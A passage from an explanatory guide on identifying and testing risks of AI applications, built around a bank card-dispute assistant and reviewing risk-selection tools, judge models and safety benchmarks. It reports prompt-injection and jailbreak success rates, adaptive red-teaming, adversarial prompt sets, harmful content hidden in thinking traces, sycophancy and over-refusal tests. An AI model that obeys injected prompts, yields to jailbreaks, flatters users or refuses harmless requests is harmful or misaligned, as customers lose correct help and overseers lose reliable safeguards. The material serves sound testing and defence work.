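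The provider classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities. The authorities can look at the system's instructions, sales material and technical documents to establish its purpose. According to the European Commission's guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough to avoid a high-risk classification if the marketing promotes those uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

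The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The dates in this table come from that article and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
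| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

If the bank offered its assistant in the EU, it would have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but the assistant would probably not be high-risk. The European Commission classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and excludes customer support and complaint handling that play no part in the evaluation. Its examples involve loans and insurance rather than card disputes, which are not on the list of high-risk uses. The assistant would become high-risk if the bank began using the conversations to judge whether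 customers could repay a loan.

The assistant still has all four risks even though it is outside the high-risk class. For example, it can leak someone's transactions, so the bank would be mistaken to skip the rule table because of the assistant's legal class.

### How far to trust the list

Rules produce the same list whenever they are given the same answers. An auditor can trace each risk back to an answer and, in software like IBM's, see how that answer changed. This is an advantage over a meeting where a few experts choose the risks that worry them. It is less certain that two people would give the same answers about the same application. Piorkowski and colleagues report no test of this, or of whether their questionnaires find the risks that experts would find by hand. An organisation can run a small test by having two people complete the form separately and comparing the resulting lists.

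The person who knows the application best often wants it approved, and answering "no" to a question saves them work. Szonyi tries to prevent gaming in two later surveys, which cover the supplier's practices and the organisation's own governance. By default, near-perfect answers to these surveys can lower a risk's likelihood by one level at most. A separate step, where users record their existing controls, can lower it by up to four levels. But a single "no" to one of the 30 earlier questions removes two risks from the list on average, so those questions are the easiest place to cheat. The guide recommends checking the excluded risks before finalising the assessment, and somebody outside the project should do this.

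Even honest answers describe only the use the builders intend. The bank excluded harmful code generation because its assistant isn't meant to write code, but the underlying model very likely can, and a customer may ask it to. The EU AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A questionnaire should do the same by including at least one question about what people might try to do with the application.

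Rules also go out of date, as the AI Act shows. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament, lawmakers added one before the Act was published in 2024. In 2026 they added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which the Commission's *AI Act* page now lists as the ninth banned practice. The Act provides for a yearly review of its list of high-risk uses, but a company's rule table will have a review date only if the company sets one.

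## Can a language model select the risks from a description of the use?

The bank could give its paragraph about the assistant to a language model and ask which entries in a taxonomy apply, instead of answering dozens of questions. A language model used this way is called a *judge model*. The bank then needs no rules, and the model may pick up details that no questionnaire covers, such as the merchants' names in the card transactions. But an auditor can no longer trace each entry back to an answer. The judge model can only generate an explanation, which may not reflect how it selected the entry.

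### The procedure in Risk Atlas Nexus

IBM's *Risk identification*, a demonstration with working code, has four steps:

1. The user describes the use in free text. IBM's example is a single sentence about giving support agents recommendations and summaries of customers' claims.
2. The user chooses a taxonomy, such as IBM's atlas or the MIT repository.
3. The user chooses a judge model and can change the worked examples in its prompt. Each example pairs some other use with a list of risks. The user can also leave the examples out.
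4. The judge model returns a structured list of risks from the taxonomy. The user can set a maximum length, which IBM sets to five in some of its runs.

The demonstration uses Granite 3.3 8B, a small IBM model, with its randomness set to zero. The same description should therefore produce nearly the same list of risks each time, even if the list is wrong.

Users will probably pay too little attention to the worked examples. To show how people can supply their own, IBM prints one about a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. It lists twelve risks, including four about a lack of transparency, but omits hallucination and the disclosure of patients' data. It also gives a judge model the chosen risks without the reasons for choosing them. A bank that copied this example might get a list with many risks about documentation and few about wrong answers, so it should write examples from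 its own past projects.

*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes an online version with nine taxonomies. The user reviews the list of risks and can open any entry to see its definition, related entries in other taxonomies, controls and benchmarks (standard tests). The list can then go to developers as a data file. The paper reports more than 5,700 visits and positive informal feedback, but it doesn't measure whether the lists are correct. Bagehorn and colleagues suggest that tools like this could largely automate risk identification, with people giving feedback and approval only when necessary. Any evidence for that has to come from studies of similar tools.

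### Usage Governance Advisor: drafting the answers

*Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier IBM system in which a model fills in the questionnaire. The user writes a short statement of the intended use. The model is given worked examples and told to reason step by step, and it drafts answers to multiple-choice, yes/no and open questions. The user then reviews the answers and confirms the type of task the application performs, such as generating or summarising text.

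A judge model next links each question and answer to risks, assesses whether the answer makes a risk larger or smaller, and rates the risk as high, medium or low. Including the questions and answers makes the result easier to check than a list of risks alone. The bank's product manager may not know whether prompt injection matters, but can see that the answer "Customers cannot type free text" is wrong.

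The system also recommends models and tests. It looks up past test results for the models in the organisation's inventory, applies the organisation's acceptance criteria, and estimates a total risk for each model. If results are missing for a relevant risk, it proposes further automated tests. Daly and colleagues say, for example, that checking for toxic language matters when an application writes text, but would be excessive when it only extracts names and other items from documents.

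The prompt that Daly and colleagues print for rating severity doesn't include the description of the use, so a film recommender and a medical chatbot could easily get the same rating. The prompt contains only one question and its answer, a definition of the risk and an average test score. In their example, the risk is personal information in training data and the score is 52%. The judge model rates the risk as medium, but its output includes the caveat that details about the context are missing and could raise the level.

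### Precision and recall

To measure how good a tool's list is, researchers compare it with a reference list, usually one that experts wrote. Suppose, in an invented case, that experts list 8 risks for the bank assistant and a tool lists 12, and that 6 risks are on both lists. *Precision* is the share of the tool's list that is also on the experts' list, which is 6 out of 12, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of the experts' list that the tool found, which is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Many studies combine the two in an *F1 score*:

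F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but recall should matter more to the bank, because an extra entry takes up a few minutes while a missing one goes untested. If one of the two missing entries is the disclosure of another customer's payments, the bank may first hear of the problem from a customer.

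Still, a tool can reach 100% recall by listing the whole taxonomy, which doesn't help the bank find which risks apply. Even a moderately long list does harm, because a reviewer who has dismissed thirty irrelevant entries will probably not read the next one very carefully, and a fixed testing budget has to cover more risks.

Some settings limit recall before the judge model runs. If the user caps the list at five risks, the tool can find at most five of the experts' eight. The taxonomy also limits which risks the judge model can select. IBM's atlas doesn't include the bank's own entry for a dispute opened without confirmation, so the bank would have to run the tool again with its own taxonomy to make that risk available.

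### RiskRAG: borrowing risks from similar models

Researchers were building tools of this kind before Risk Atlas Nexus. Farsight (2024) used a language model to suggest possible uses and harms to people writing prompts for an application. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tools treated all models of a type alike. For example, they would give the same risks for an image generator trained on pornography as for one trained only on safe pictures.

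RiskRAG therefore starts from a description of the model. It searches for the *model cards* (documentation pages that developers publish) of similar models and for similar cases in a public database of AI incidents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrites the results as short risk statements and matches them to four likely uses. RiskRAG ranks a risk higher if it affects more of those uses or has caused harm in a real incident.

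Rao and colleagues had little good source material. Of about 461,000 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. That left 2,672 distinct cards, and they also had 649 incidents.

To measure accuracy, they gave RiskRAG only the model descriptions from 215 popular cards and compared its output with the risks that the developers had listed. Software counted two risks as a match if their meanings were similar enough. The table shows the results for the search method they chose. The last column gives rough figures, calculated from the precision and recall, for a model whose card lists 8 risks.

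| Similar cards retrieved | Precision | Recall | Approximate length of RiskRAG's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 71% | 18 |
| 10 | 20% | 75% | 30 |
| 15 | 15% | 78% | 42 |

Going from 5 cards to 15 adds about 24 entries to the list and finds about 0.5 more reference risks on average. Rao and colleagues chose 10 cards. An older search method that only compares how often words occur did just as well with 10 cards, with 21% precision and 75% recall.

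Precision is low partly because the reference lists are incomplete. The card for Google's Flan-T5-large mentions biased training data and explicit content. RiskRAG added hallucination and misinformation, which are relevant but count as errors because the card omits them. Rao and colleagues inspected the output for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the retrieved risks to be relevant. True precision is therefore higher than 20%, but a check of ten models by the tool's designers can't establish how much higher. Some of the other errors were near-duplicates, which a later step in RiskRAG is supposed to reduce.

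They also asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two models and explain their choice, once with a RiskRAG report and once with the risk sections of ordinary model cards. Developers and designers gave better explanations with RiskRAG, but the improvement for media professionals was not statistically significant. In each group, between 58% and 70% preferred the RiskRAG report. These results are decent evidence that the reports help people reason about risks, but they don't show that the lists of risks are complete.

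### A harder test: government privacy assessments

Model cards describe a model in general, but the bank needs the risks of one particular system. US federal agencies publish *privacy impact assessments*, in which their staff describe a system that collects personal information, list its privacy risks and explain what they are doing about them. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined 499 of these documents and kept the 73 in which the description could be cleanly separated from the risks. It asked five language models to list up to ten privacy risks from each description. Another model then compared their answers with the 451 risk passages in the original documents.

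The best F1 was 0.40, from GPT-5.4-mini, with 44% precision and 42% recall. As a baseline, Zheng and colleagues scored each system against the real risks of another chosen at random, which gave an F1 of 0.18. The models were clearly using the descriptions, but even the best one missed more than half of the risks the agencies had recorded.

Recall is much lower here than for RiskRAG, probably because an agency's risks depend on the details of its system, while model cards tend to repeat the same general warnings. The five models were also small, and far weaker than the leading models of December 2026. A bank that used a current model as its judge could reasonably expect higher recall, but these results don't show how much higher.

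The types of risk the tools missed may be more useful to know than the averages. Across all models and prompts, the tools missed 31% of the risks about security breaches and unauthorised access, the most common type, and 91% of the risks about people being unable to see, correct or challenge information about themselves. For the bank assistant, one such risk is that a customer can't get a wrongly recorded dispute corrected.

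### LITMUS: evidence before a risk goes on the list

A judge model can attach a risk to a use without giving any source. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, present an IBM system that looks for published evidence first. It takes one use and one risk from MIT's 24 subdomains and works as follows:

1. It joins the two in a claim, such as "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation is a risk in AI-powered vehicle speech-command systems".
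2. It splits the claim into smaller claims about parts of the use, and replaces vague references with names.
3. It searches the web for text that bears on each smaller claim.
4. It estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true, given whether the retrieved texts support or contradict it. A smaller claim counts as supported if it is more likely true than false.
5. It divides the number of supported claims by the total. If the result is above 0.5, the verdict is "supporting", and otherwise it is "contradicting".

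The speech-command example produced two smaller claims, and LITMUS found support for both, so the score was 1. If it had found support for only one, the score would have been exactly 0.5 and the verdict "contradicting".

The name of that second verdict is misleading, because the verdict also covers cases where the search found nothing decisive. So LITMUS will tend to reject a new risk that nobody has written about. Tirupathi and colleagues observed this with risks from interactions among several AI systems, because there is little literature on them. They recommend treating such results as gaps in the evidence.

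#### The test and its results

Tirupathi and colleagues tested LITMUS on 320 pairs of a use and a risk. For 200 of them, they took real incidents from the AI Incident Database, had a language model rewrite each as a neutral description of the system before anything went wrong, and paired the description with the risk that had materialised. No database records risks that don't apply, so they had ChatGPT invent the other 120 pairs, five for each subdomain. In one of these, the risk is unfair discrimination and the use is a lane-change system that responds only to distance and speed readings from its sensors.

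The baseline was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which answered without the LITMUS search. Both systems assessed every pair twice, once with the claim that the risk applies and once with the claim that it doesn't. The percentages and F1 scores below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| System and claim | Real risks found (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
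|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 199 | 32 | 86% | 99.5% | 90% | 0.92 |
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 196 | 33 | 86% | 98% | 88% | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 200 | 55 | 78% | 100% | 83% | 0.88 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 177 | 11 | 94% | 88.5% | 89% | 0.91 |

(The paper gives an accuracy of 94% in the last case, but its counts of correct and incorrect answers work out at 89%.)

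With the positive claim, the search did not improve accuracy. With the negative claim, GPT-OSS-120B raised many more false alarms and LITMUS raised fewer, which is the main result in LITMUS's favour. But LITMUS runs on a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and without a test of Llama alone, it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the evidence.

LITMUS changed its verdict on at least 41 of the 320 pairs when given the negative claim, although Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it is not sensitive to how the claim is worded. Its F1 was the same both times only because its errors moved in opposite directions. With the negative claim, it missed 19 more real risks (23 instead of 4) but raised 22 fewer false alarms. A bank would care about the extra misses in particular. GPT-OSS-120B changed its verdict on at least 24 pairs.

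#### Why the scores flatter the tool

The invented pairs are probably easier than the decisions a bank faces. Few people would think discrimination is a risk of a sensor-driven lane change, but a bank has to decide borderline cases, such as whether overreliance is a serious problem for an assistant that explains card fees. The real incidents also provide only one known risk per use. The 98% recall is therefore the share of those risks that LITMUS recognised when asked about each one, and doesn't show that it would list 98% of the risks an expert would.

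The scores also depend on what share of the pairs are real risks. A tool that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.77 on this test, because most of the pairs are real risks. In practice, most of the 24 subdomains may not apply. If 6 applied to the bank assistant and 18 didn't, then at the error rates for the positive claim, LITMUS would find nearly all of the 6 but also list about 5 that don't apply. Its precision would drop from 86% to roughly 54%. The list would still be useful, and producing it would take about an hour on a laptop, at two to three minutes per pair.

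### PASTA: one description, five laws

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses a judge model for a related task, finding where a system might conflict with a law. The user describes the system in 23 sections, on topics such as intended users, data and human oversight. PASTA compares this description with the EU AI Act, Colorado's AI law, a proposed Canadian AI law, and the privacy laws of the EU and California. It first discards uninformative pairs of a section and a legal article, such as the developer's contact details and a rule on risk assessment. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then scores each remaining pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (a critical violation). A full run takes under two minutes and costs about $3.

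Three lawyers checked 324 of these pairs, drawn from three systems and two of the five laws, and spent nearly nine hours each on average. The rank correlation between PASTA's scores and the lawyers' median scores was 0.63 for violations and 0.76 for the relevance of a section to an article (1 would mean the same order throughout). PASTA was within one point of the lawyers on 94% of the violation scores and 87% of the relevance scores.

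The 94% is less impressive than it looks because most of the violation scores were low, so a tool that always answered 0 or 1 would also come close most of the time. In the serious cases, PASTA tended to underrate the violation. Yang and colleagues describe this as conservative, but somebody screening a system for legal problems would rather the tool overrated violations. The check also used the sections to which PASTA had given the highest violation scores, so it could easily have overlooked sections where a lawyer would have found a problem and PASTA didn't.

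In a separate study, 12 people who build AI systems took an average of 28 minutes to write the description. One said that if PASTA flagged something, they might delete it from the documentation. Deleting it would also hide the problem from any other tool that reads only a description, including Risk Atlas Nexus.

### How firm is the reference?

All these scores depend on somebody's opinion of the right answer, and experts often disagree. Tirupathi and colleagues had three experts examine 50 of LITMUS's results. Any two of them agreed 87% of the time on whether the specific risk scenario was consistent with the described use. They agreed only 67% of the time on whether the retrieved text was relevant, and 62% on whether LITMUS had correctly labelled it as supporting or contradicting the risk. Agreement among PASTA's lawyers was moderate, at 0.59 for violations on a scale where 1 is perfect.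 Tirupathi and colleagues note that Farsight's researchers had the same difficulty, and argue that two equally informed experts can legitimately disagree about a risk because the answer depends partly on which harms they think matter.

This makes a recall of 75% hard to interpret. If a second expert would also have found only 75% of the risks on the first expert's list, the tool is as good as the second expert. The most informative comparison would be between full lists that two experts wrote independently for the same use, but none of these four studies included one.

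#### Does the list change with the judge model or the wording?

The risks selected depend on the model and the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave five models the same prompt, and recall ranged from 17% to 40%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the weakest model's recall from 17% to 26%, but lowered another's from 36% to 31%. Users of Risk Atlas Nexus can choose the judge model, but Vejsbjerg and colleagues don't report how much this choice affects the list of risks. An organisation should therefore record which model and prompt produced each list.

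The effect of rewording the description is still unknown. Tirupathi and colleagues reversed the claim about the risk but left the description of the use unchanged, and the other three studies didn't compare different descriptions of the same system. They do warn that LITMUS finds less evidence when the description is terse. We therefore don't know how much the bank's two sentences about what the assistant can't do would affect which risks a model selects.

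#### Do the cited sources support the risk?

A language model without a search tool is a poor source of references. Tirupathi and colleagues checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B and found that only a third had the title of a real paper. Fewer than one in five had the author, year, venue and link all correct.

LITMUS avoids this problem because its sources come from a search, but a real source can still be irrelevant. In the expert check, a majority considered the retrieved text relevant in 38 of the 47 cases where there was a majority view. In one printed example, LITMUS cites 14 sources on discrimination for the speech-command system, but only one has speech recognition in its title and several of the others are about self-driving cars. In another, for a system that analyses data to manage a fleet of vehicles, LITMUS lists exposure to toxic content with a probability of 0.98. The evidence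 it gives is a general statement that training data from the web is likely to contain such content.

LITMUS made the opposite mistake with a system that predicts house prices. The case was based on a real incident, in which the property company Zillow closed its home-buying division after inaccurate predictions. LITMUS found articles about highly accurate price models and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk of poor performance. Published research is a biased guide to this risk because people are more likely to publish a model that works.

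### Using a judge model for the bank assistant

An easy way for the bank to use a judge model is to add the risks it selects to the rule table's list. The combined list can't have lower recall than either list alone, though it will probably contain more irrelevant entries. The product manager and an engineer could each write a description of the assistant, and the bank could run each description through the same two judge models, which would produce four lists. If the lists differ a lot, the bank shouldn't rely on any one of them.

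Agreement between the lists should reassure the bank only slightly, because different models can miss the same risks. Zheng and colleagues' five models all missed risks about access and correction, with an overall miss rate of 91%. Somebody who handles customers' complaints should therefore read the final list and add what is missing, starting with what happens when the assistant records a dispute wrongly.

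## How is each selected risk turned into a test?

The bank's list now includes prompt injection, but engineers can't test for it until they decide what counts as a failure, what to send the assistant and how to judge the result. Public benchmarks come with those decisions already made, but usually not for a particular use, according to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework*.

### The parts of a test

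A test has six parts. The table shows them for one simple risk, that the bank assistant abuses an angry customer. The numbers are invented.

| Part | What the tester decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What counts as a failure | The assistant insults the customer or swears |
| Inputs | What the assistant receives | 200 complaints, half of them rude |
| Test conditions | The version, settings, length of conversation and number of tries | The version due for release, five customer messages per conversation, three runs each |
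| Grader | Who or what judges each result | A judge model with a written standard, and staff who check a sample |
| Metric | How the judgements become a number | The share of conversations with at least one insult |
| Pass mark | The result needed to pass | No insults in 600 conversations |

The team should set the pass mark before it runs the test. If people see a 4% failure rate first, they can easily persuade themselves that 5% was always acceptable.

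#### Test conditions

The number of tries can greatly change a test's result. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to make AI models misbehave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts against 26 models succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, someone who tried 15 times would succeed at least once about 35% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures, but the success rate of a single try understates what a persistent attacker can do.

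Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark allows up to 15 attacks. Prompt injection succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

A model's test results can also differ greatly between single messages and longer conversations, according to a study by Cisco, a networking and security company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Cisco recommends a manual review of any model with a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two, and eight of the 15 models it tested had one. NIST's framework and the EU AI Act both call for tests of resistance to attack, but neither specifies how many messages a test should include.

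Cisco also suggests holding back a new version if its results worsen by three percentage points in the most important categories. This rule is easier to set than an absolute pass mark, but a model that gets two points worse with every release would pass each time. The team should therefore also compare each version with a fixed starting point.

#### Graders

A grader can be ordinary code, a person or another model. Code costs little to run and is consistent, but it works only when a failure leaves a definite trace, such as a wrong amount or a new entry in a database. For failures without such a trace, NVIDIA's *Safety Harness Evaluations* pairs a fixed set of prompts with a guard model, which checks the replies against 12 categories of hazard. An organisation that plans to use the same guard model as its live filter should choose a different grader, because any harmful reply that the guard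 model misses would pass both the test and the filter.

Testers also have to decide which parts of a model's output to grade. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models. In some cases the answer was fine, but the model had written secret or forbidden content in its *thinking trace*, the working text that comes before an answer. A standard benchmark passed these cases because it graded only the answer. This would matter to the bank if it kept the traces in logs that many employees can read.

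When an application can take actions, the grader should check the final outcome. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* criticises tests that grade only the next action an AI system proposes. These tests miss a harmful action that comes three steps later, or one that reaches the same result with a different tool.

### Narrowing a vague risk until it can be measured

"Bias" is too broad to test, because it could refer to almost any difference in how a model treats people or subjects. Hirundo, a company that modifies models to remove unwanted behaviour, narrowed it a long way in a study of *decision models*, small models that decide what other AI systems may answer, search for or do. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, describes a test that we can break into four choices:

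1. The outcome is a score out of 100 for how strongly the model favours restricting a request.
2. The comparison is between requests about China and similar requests about other places.
3. The inputs are 496 matched pairs of requests.
4. The metric is the difference in score between the two kinds of request, which should be about zero.

A model from the search company Perplexity scored the requests about China 16 points higher, while one of OpenAI's models had a gap of −0.2. Hirundo released patches for the models in the same article, so it had a commercial reason to find a problem, but the measure is specific enough for others to repeat.

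A narrow test leaves out most of the original risk. These figures don't show how the models treat requests about Nigeria, or whether they treat women and men alike. An organisation should therefore keep the broad risk on its list and record which part the test covers.

The bank can narrow "unequal treatment of customers" in the same way. It could write 200 questions about fees in standard English, rewrite each as a customer with limited English might put it, and compare how often the assistant gets the fee right in each version. The bank can check its definition of the behaviour by having two people grade the same 20 answers separately. If they often disagree, the definition isn't clear enough.

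### IBM's model risk evaluation engine

IBM sells a ready-made set of tests as part of watsonx.governance. *Model risk evaluation engine* describes software that measures eight risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas. The last column of this table shows how each risk applies to the bank assistant.

| Risk | What IBM means by it | Relevance to the bank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content | Customers would see it |
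| Harmful output | Language that could lead to physical harm, or is otherwise unsafe | Low for questions about cards |
| Hallucination | Content that is inaccurate given the training data or input | High, but standard data won't include the bank's fees |
| Prompt injection | A manipulated prompt that forces unexpected output | High, but standard data won't include the bank's dispute tool |
| Jailbreaking | An attempt to break through the model's guardrails | Moderate, since any customer can try |
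| Output bias | Content that represents groups or individuals unfairly | Differs from giving some customers worse answers |
| Prompt leaking | An attempt to extract the application's instructions | Low, unless they contain secrets |
| Harmful code generation | Code that causes harm or affects other systems | None while the assistant can't run code |

The bank's rule table selected the disclosure of a customer's personal data, which is not one of the eight, so the bank would have to add that test itself. Cassagnol and Hind explain that users can supply their own risks, datasets and scoring functions, and that a scoring function can be a fixed rule or a judge model.

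The user names the model, picks some or all of the eight risks and sets a maximum number of prompts. The engine can test models on watsonx.ai, IBM's platform for running models, or models that run elsewhere if the user writes the code to connect them. For each risk, it tests the model on one or more standard datasets and calculates the scores. The user can view these as a table or chart, export them as a PDF or save them in IBM's Governance console.

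IBM doesn't name the datasets or metrics in this documentation. Someone who reads only the PDF might see a figure for hallucination without knowing whether the questions were about medicine, history or a document supplied with the prompt. The bank should find out what the questions were about before it compares two models on that figure. It also needs a watsonx.ai account to measure prompt injection, prompt leaking, jailbreaking and harmful code generation. Because the bank runs its model in-house to protect customer data, it should check what the engine sends to that account.

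IBM suggests 50 prompts for a quick run and the full dataset for meaningful results. A quick run can miss rare failures. If a model fails on 2% of prompts, a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of including no failures.

The console also saves time by returning stored scores instead of recalculating them. But a bank that fine-tunes its model and keeps the old name could mistake the old version's scores for the new version's. Giving each version a new name is a simple precaution.

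### NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench

Model Risk Bench starts from the 30 risk types that Microsoft and NVIDIA defined and adds tests and *post-training*. Post-training is further training, meant here to correct weaknesses found in testing. NVIDIA built the suite with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that NVIDIA launched in July 2026 and the Linux Foundation now oversees. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the suite is on GitHub, and the partners are working on testing open-weight models, post-training them, and detecting or reducing risks.

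*助力 AI 管控：英伟达推出 Model Risk Bench 模型风险评估套件*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Cisco supplied models and tools for code security, content safety, checking tool calls, protecting personal information and tracing a model's origin. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, is working with NVIDIA on monitors that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent. These contributions are mostly controls, so an organisation that installs them still has to find out how well they work.

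Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked on post-training. Its *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how the company made NVIDIA's Nemotron models safer in four of the taxonomy's risk areas. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan is releasing 12 safety benchmarks it developed with NVIDIA. Gray Swan's tracker groups general risks under almost the same five headings as the taxonomy.

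A shared definition doesn't guarantee that a test exists for it, so the bank should go through the 30 types and mark which ones have a test that suits its assistant. Another problem is that developers can train on any of the suite's prompts that are public. Gray Swan keeps its own benchmark questions private for this reason, but that means outsiders can't check whether they are any good.

#### One benchmark in detail

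Writing a careful set of test prompts takes a lot of work. For Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark, experts wrote more than 1,010 adversarial prompts (prompts designed to make a model misbehave) based on US and international law. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial offences. Scale published 500 of them and kept the rest private.

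Each harmful prompt has a harmless partner on a similar subject. In an example of this kind of contrast from Scale's article on Nemotron, a defence analyst asks a model to summarise public reports of an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. The model should help with the first request and refuse the second.

Scale wrote a separate marking guide for each prompt, and several judge models use it to assess the reply. This is more precise than searching for words such as "sorry" or "I can't", because a model can apologise and still give the harmful answer. The results go into two scores. The Average Risk Score measures the tendency to produce potentially harmful content, and the Over-Refusal Score measures *over-refusal*, which means declining harmless requests. A model that refuses everything gets the best possible Average Risk Score and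 the worst possible Over-Refusal Score.

The bank could use this design, though few of the Fortress prompts would suit its assistant. A customer who wants to protect their card may ask how criminals copy cards. The assistant should answer that question, but it shouldn't help someone copy a card.

#### NeMo Gym, the software that runs the tests

Prompts alone aren't enough to test an application that looks up accounts and takes actions. It needs somewhere to act, such as a copy of the bank's systems filled with invented customers. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym calls such a setting an *environment*, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe how the software coordinates the AI system, the resources it uses, the grader and the clean-up afterwards. A run works roughly like this:

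1. The tester chooses an environment and the AI system to test.
2. The software gives the system a task and lets it work, usually in an isolated space where it can't affect anything real.
3. A *verifier*, which is NVIDIA's name for the grader, scores the result and can record why the system failed.
4. The software repeats the task, then reports how much the results varied and a 95% confidence interval.
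5. It saves the full record, so the tester can later run a corrected grader on the old results without running the model again.

The last step would save the bank a lot of time if it discovered that its judge model had misunderstood the fee schedule.

Runs can also crash. NeMo Gym can count missing runs as zero, so that a system doesn't get a high average from the few tasks it finished. This is cautious when higher scores are better. But if the score is the share of attacks that succeeded, counting missing runs as zero would make the system look safer than it is.

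The catalogue includes an environment for conversations about retail banking, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant knows this bank's fees. Another environment tests *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A third tests social bias, and gives separate scores for whether the answer is correct and whether the explanation relies on stereotypes. Separate scores are useful because a model can reach the right answer for an offensive reason. NeMo Gym can also generate customer-service scenarios, with rules and tools, and simulate the customer.

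### Where the inputs come from

Testers can use a fixed benchmark, have a model generate inputs, pay experts to attack the application, or draw on the organisation's own records.

| Source of inputs | Cost | Coverage | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Low | Many general risks, but nothing specific to the organisation | Low |
| Generated tests | Low to moderate | Thousands of variations on the situations that the designers describe | Moderate |
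| Expert adversarial testing | High | Deep in some places and thin in others | High for deliberate attacks |
| The organisation's own records | Moderate, mostly staff time | Only what has already happened | High for ordinary use |

A fixed benchmark makes two models easier to compare because both get the same questions, but it is weaker evidence for a decision to deploy. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Tashev et al., 2025) sorts the ways that benchmarks become unreliable into bias, variance, coverage and people's ability to understand the results. The last is easy to forget. A risk committee may misread "98% on prompt injection" as a result for its own application, when the score covers only the benchmark's questions.

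A fixed set also can't adapt to the model's replies. Ubicloud compared standard benchmarks with automated attacks that do adapt. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than the open-weight models on the standard benchmarks and much better under the adaptive attacks, so someone who looked only at the benchmarks would have underestimated the difference.

Generated tests can come much closer to real work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* turns real-world attacks into new test cases, sets them in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks the outcome with fixed rules. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark whose attacks have worked on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but according to iAfrica's figures, Gray Swan's attacks also worked on that model 2.5% of the time.

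The results of expert testing depend heavily on who does it. Of the 4,508 people whose attempts Gray Swan counts, only 1,179 (about one in four) got a model to misbehave even once, so a bank that asks two of its own engineers to spend an afternoon trying to break its application could easily find nothing. Good attackers are also expensive. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024, and its new contest offers another $300,000, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). A private test of one application should cost far less than a public contest on dozens of models, but it would still need skilled people for days or weeks.

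The bank's own records are probably its most underrated source. Call-centre transcripts contain real customer questions, including confused and badly spelled ones. Staff have to remove personal details and write correct answers, which is slow. The records are good for testing for false answers, but poor for testing prompt injection because they can't include problems that only arise with an AI assistant.

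### Two tests for the bank assistant

#### False answers

The behaviour to measure is a wrong statement about a fee or card term that a customer could act on. Spelling mistakes and correct answers in an awkward style don't count.

The bank prepares 350 questions. It takes 150 from call-centre transcripts and writes another 100 so that every entry in the fee schedule comes up at least once, including the rare ones. Another 50 have no answer in the documents, so the assistant should pass the customer to a person. The last 50 each contain a mistake, as in "Since withdrawals abroad are free, how much can I take out?", because an overly agreeable assistant may answer the question without correcting it.

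The test uses the whole assistant with the documents it will have at release, and runs every question three times. The correct answers come from the department that sets the fees. If they came from the help pages, the assistant would pass by repeating an outdated page.

A judge model compares each answer with the correct one. Code could check a single amount, but many answers have conditions, such as three free withdrawals a month and a charge after that. Staff grade 100 answers by hand to see how often the judge is wrong. The main metric is the share of answers that contain a false statement. The bank also counts how often the assistant hands off a customer whose question it could have answered, because an assistant that never answered would make no false statements.

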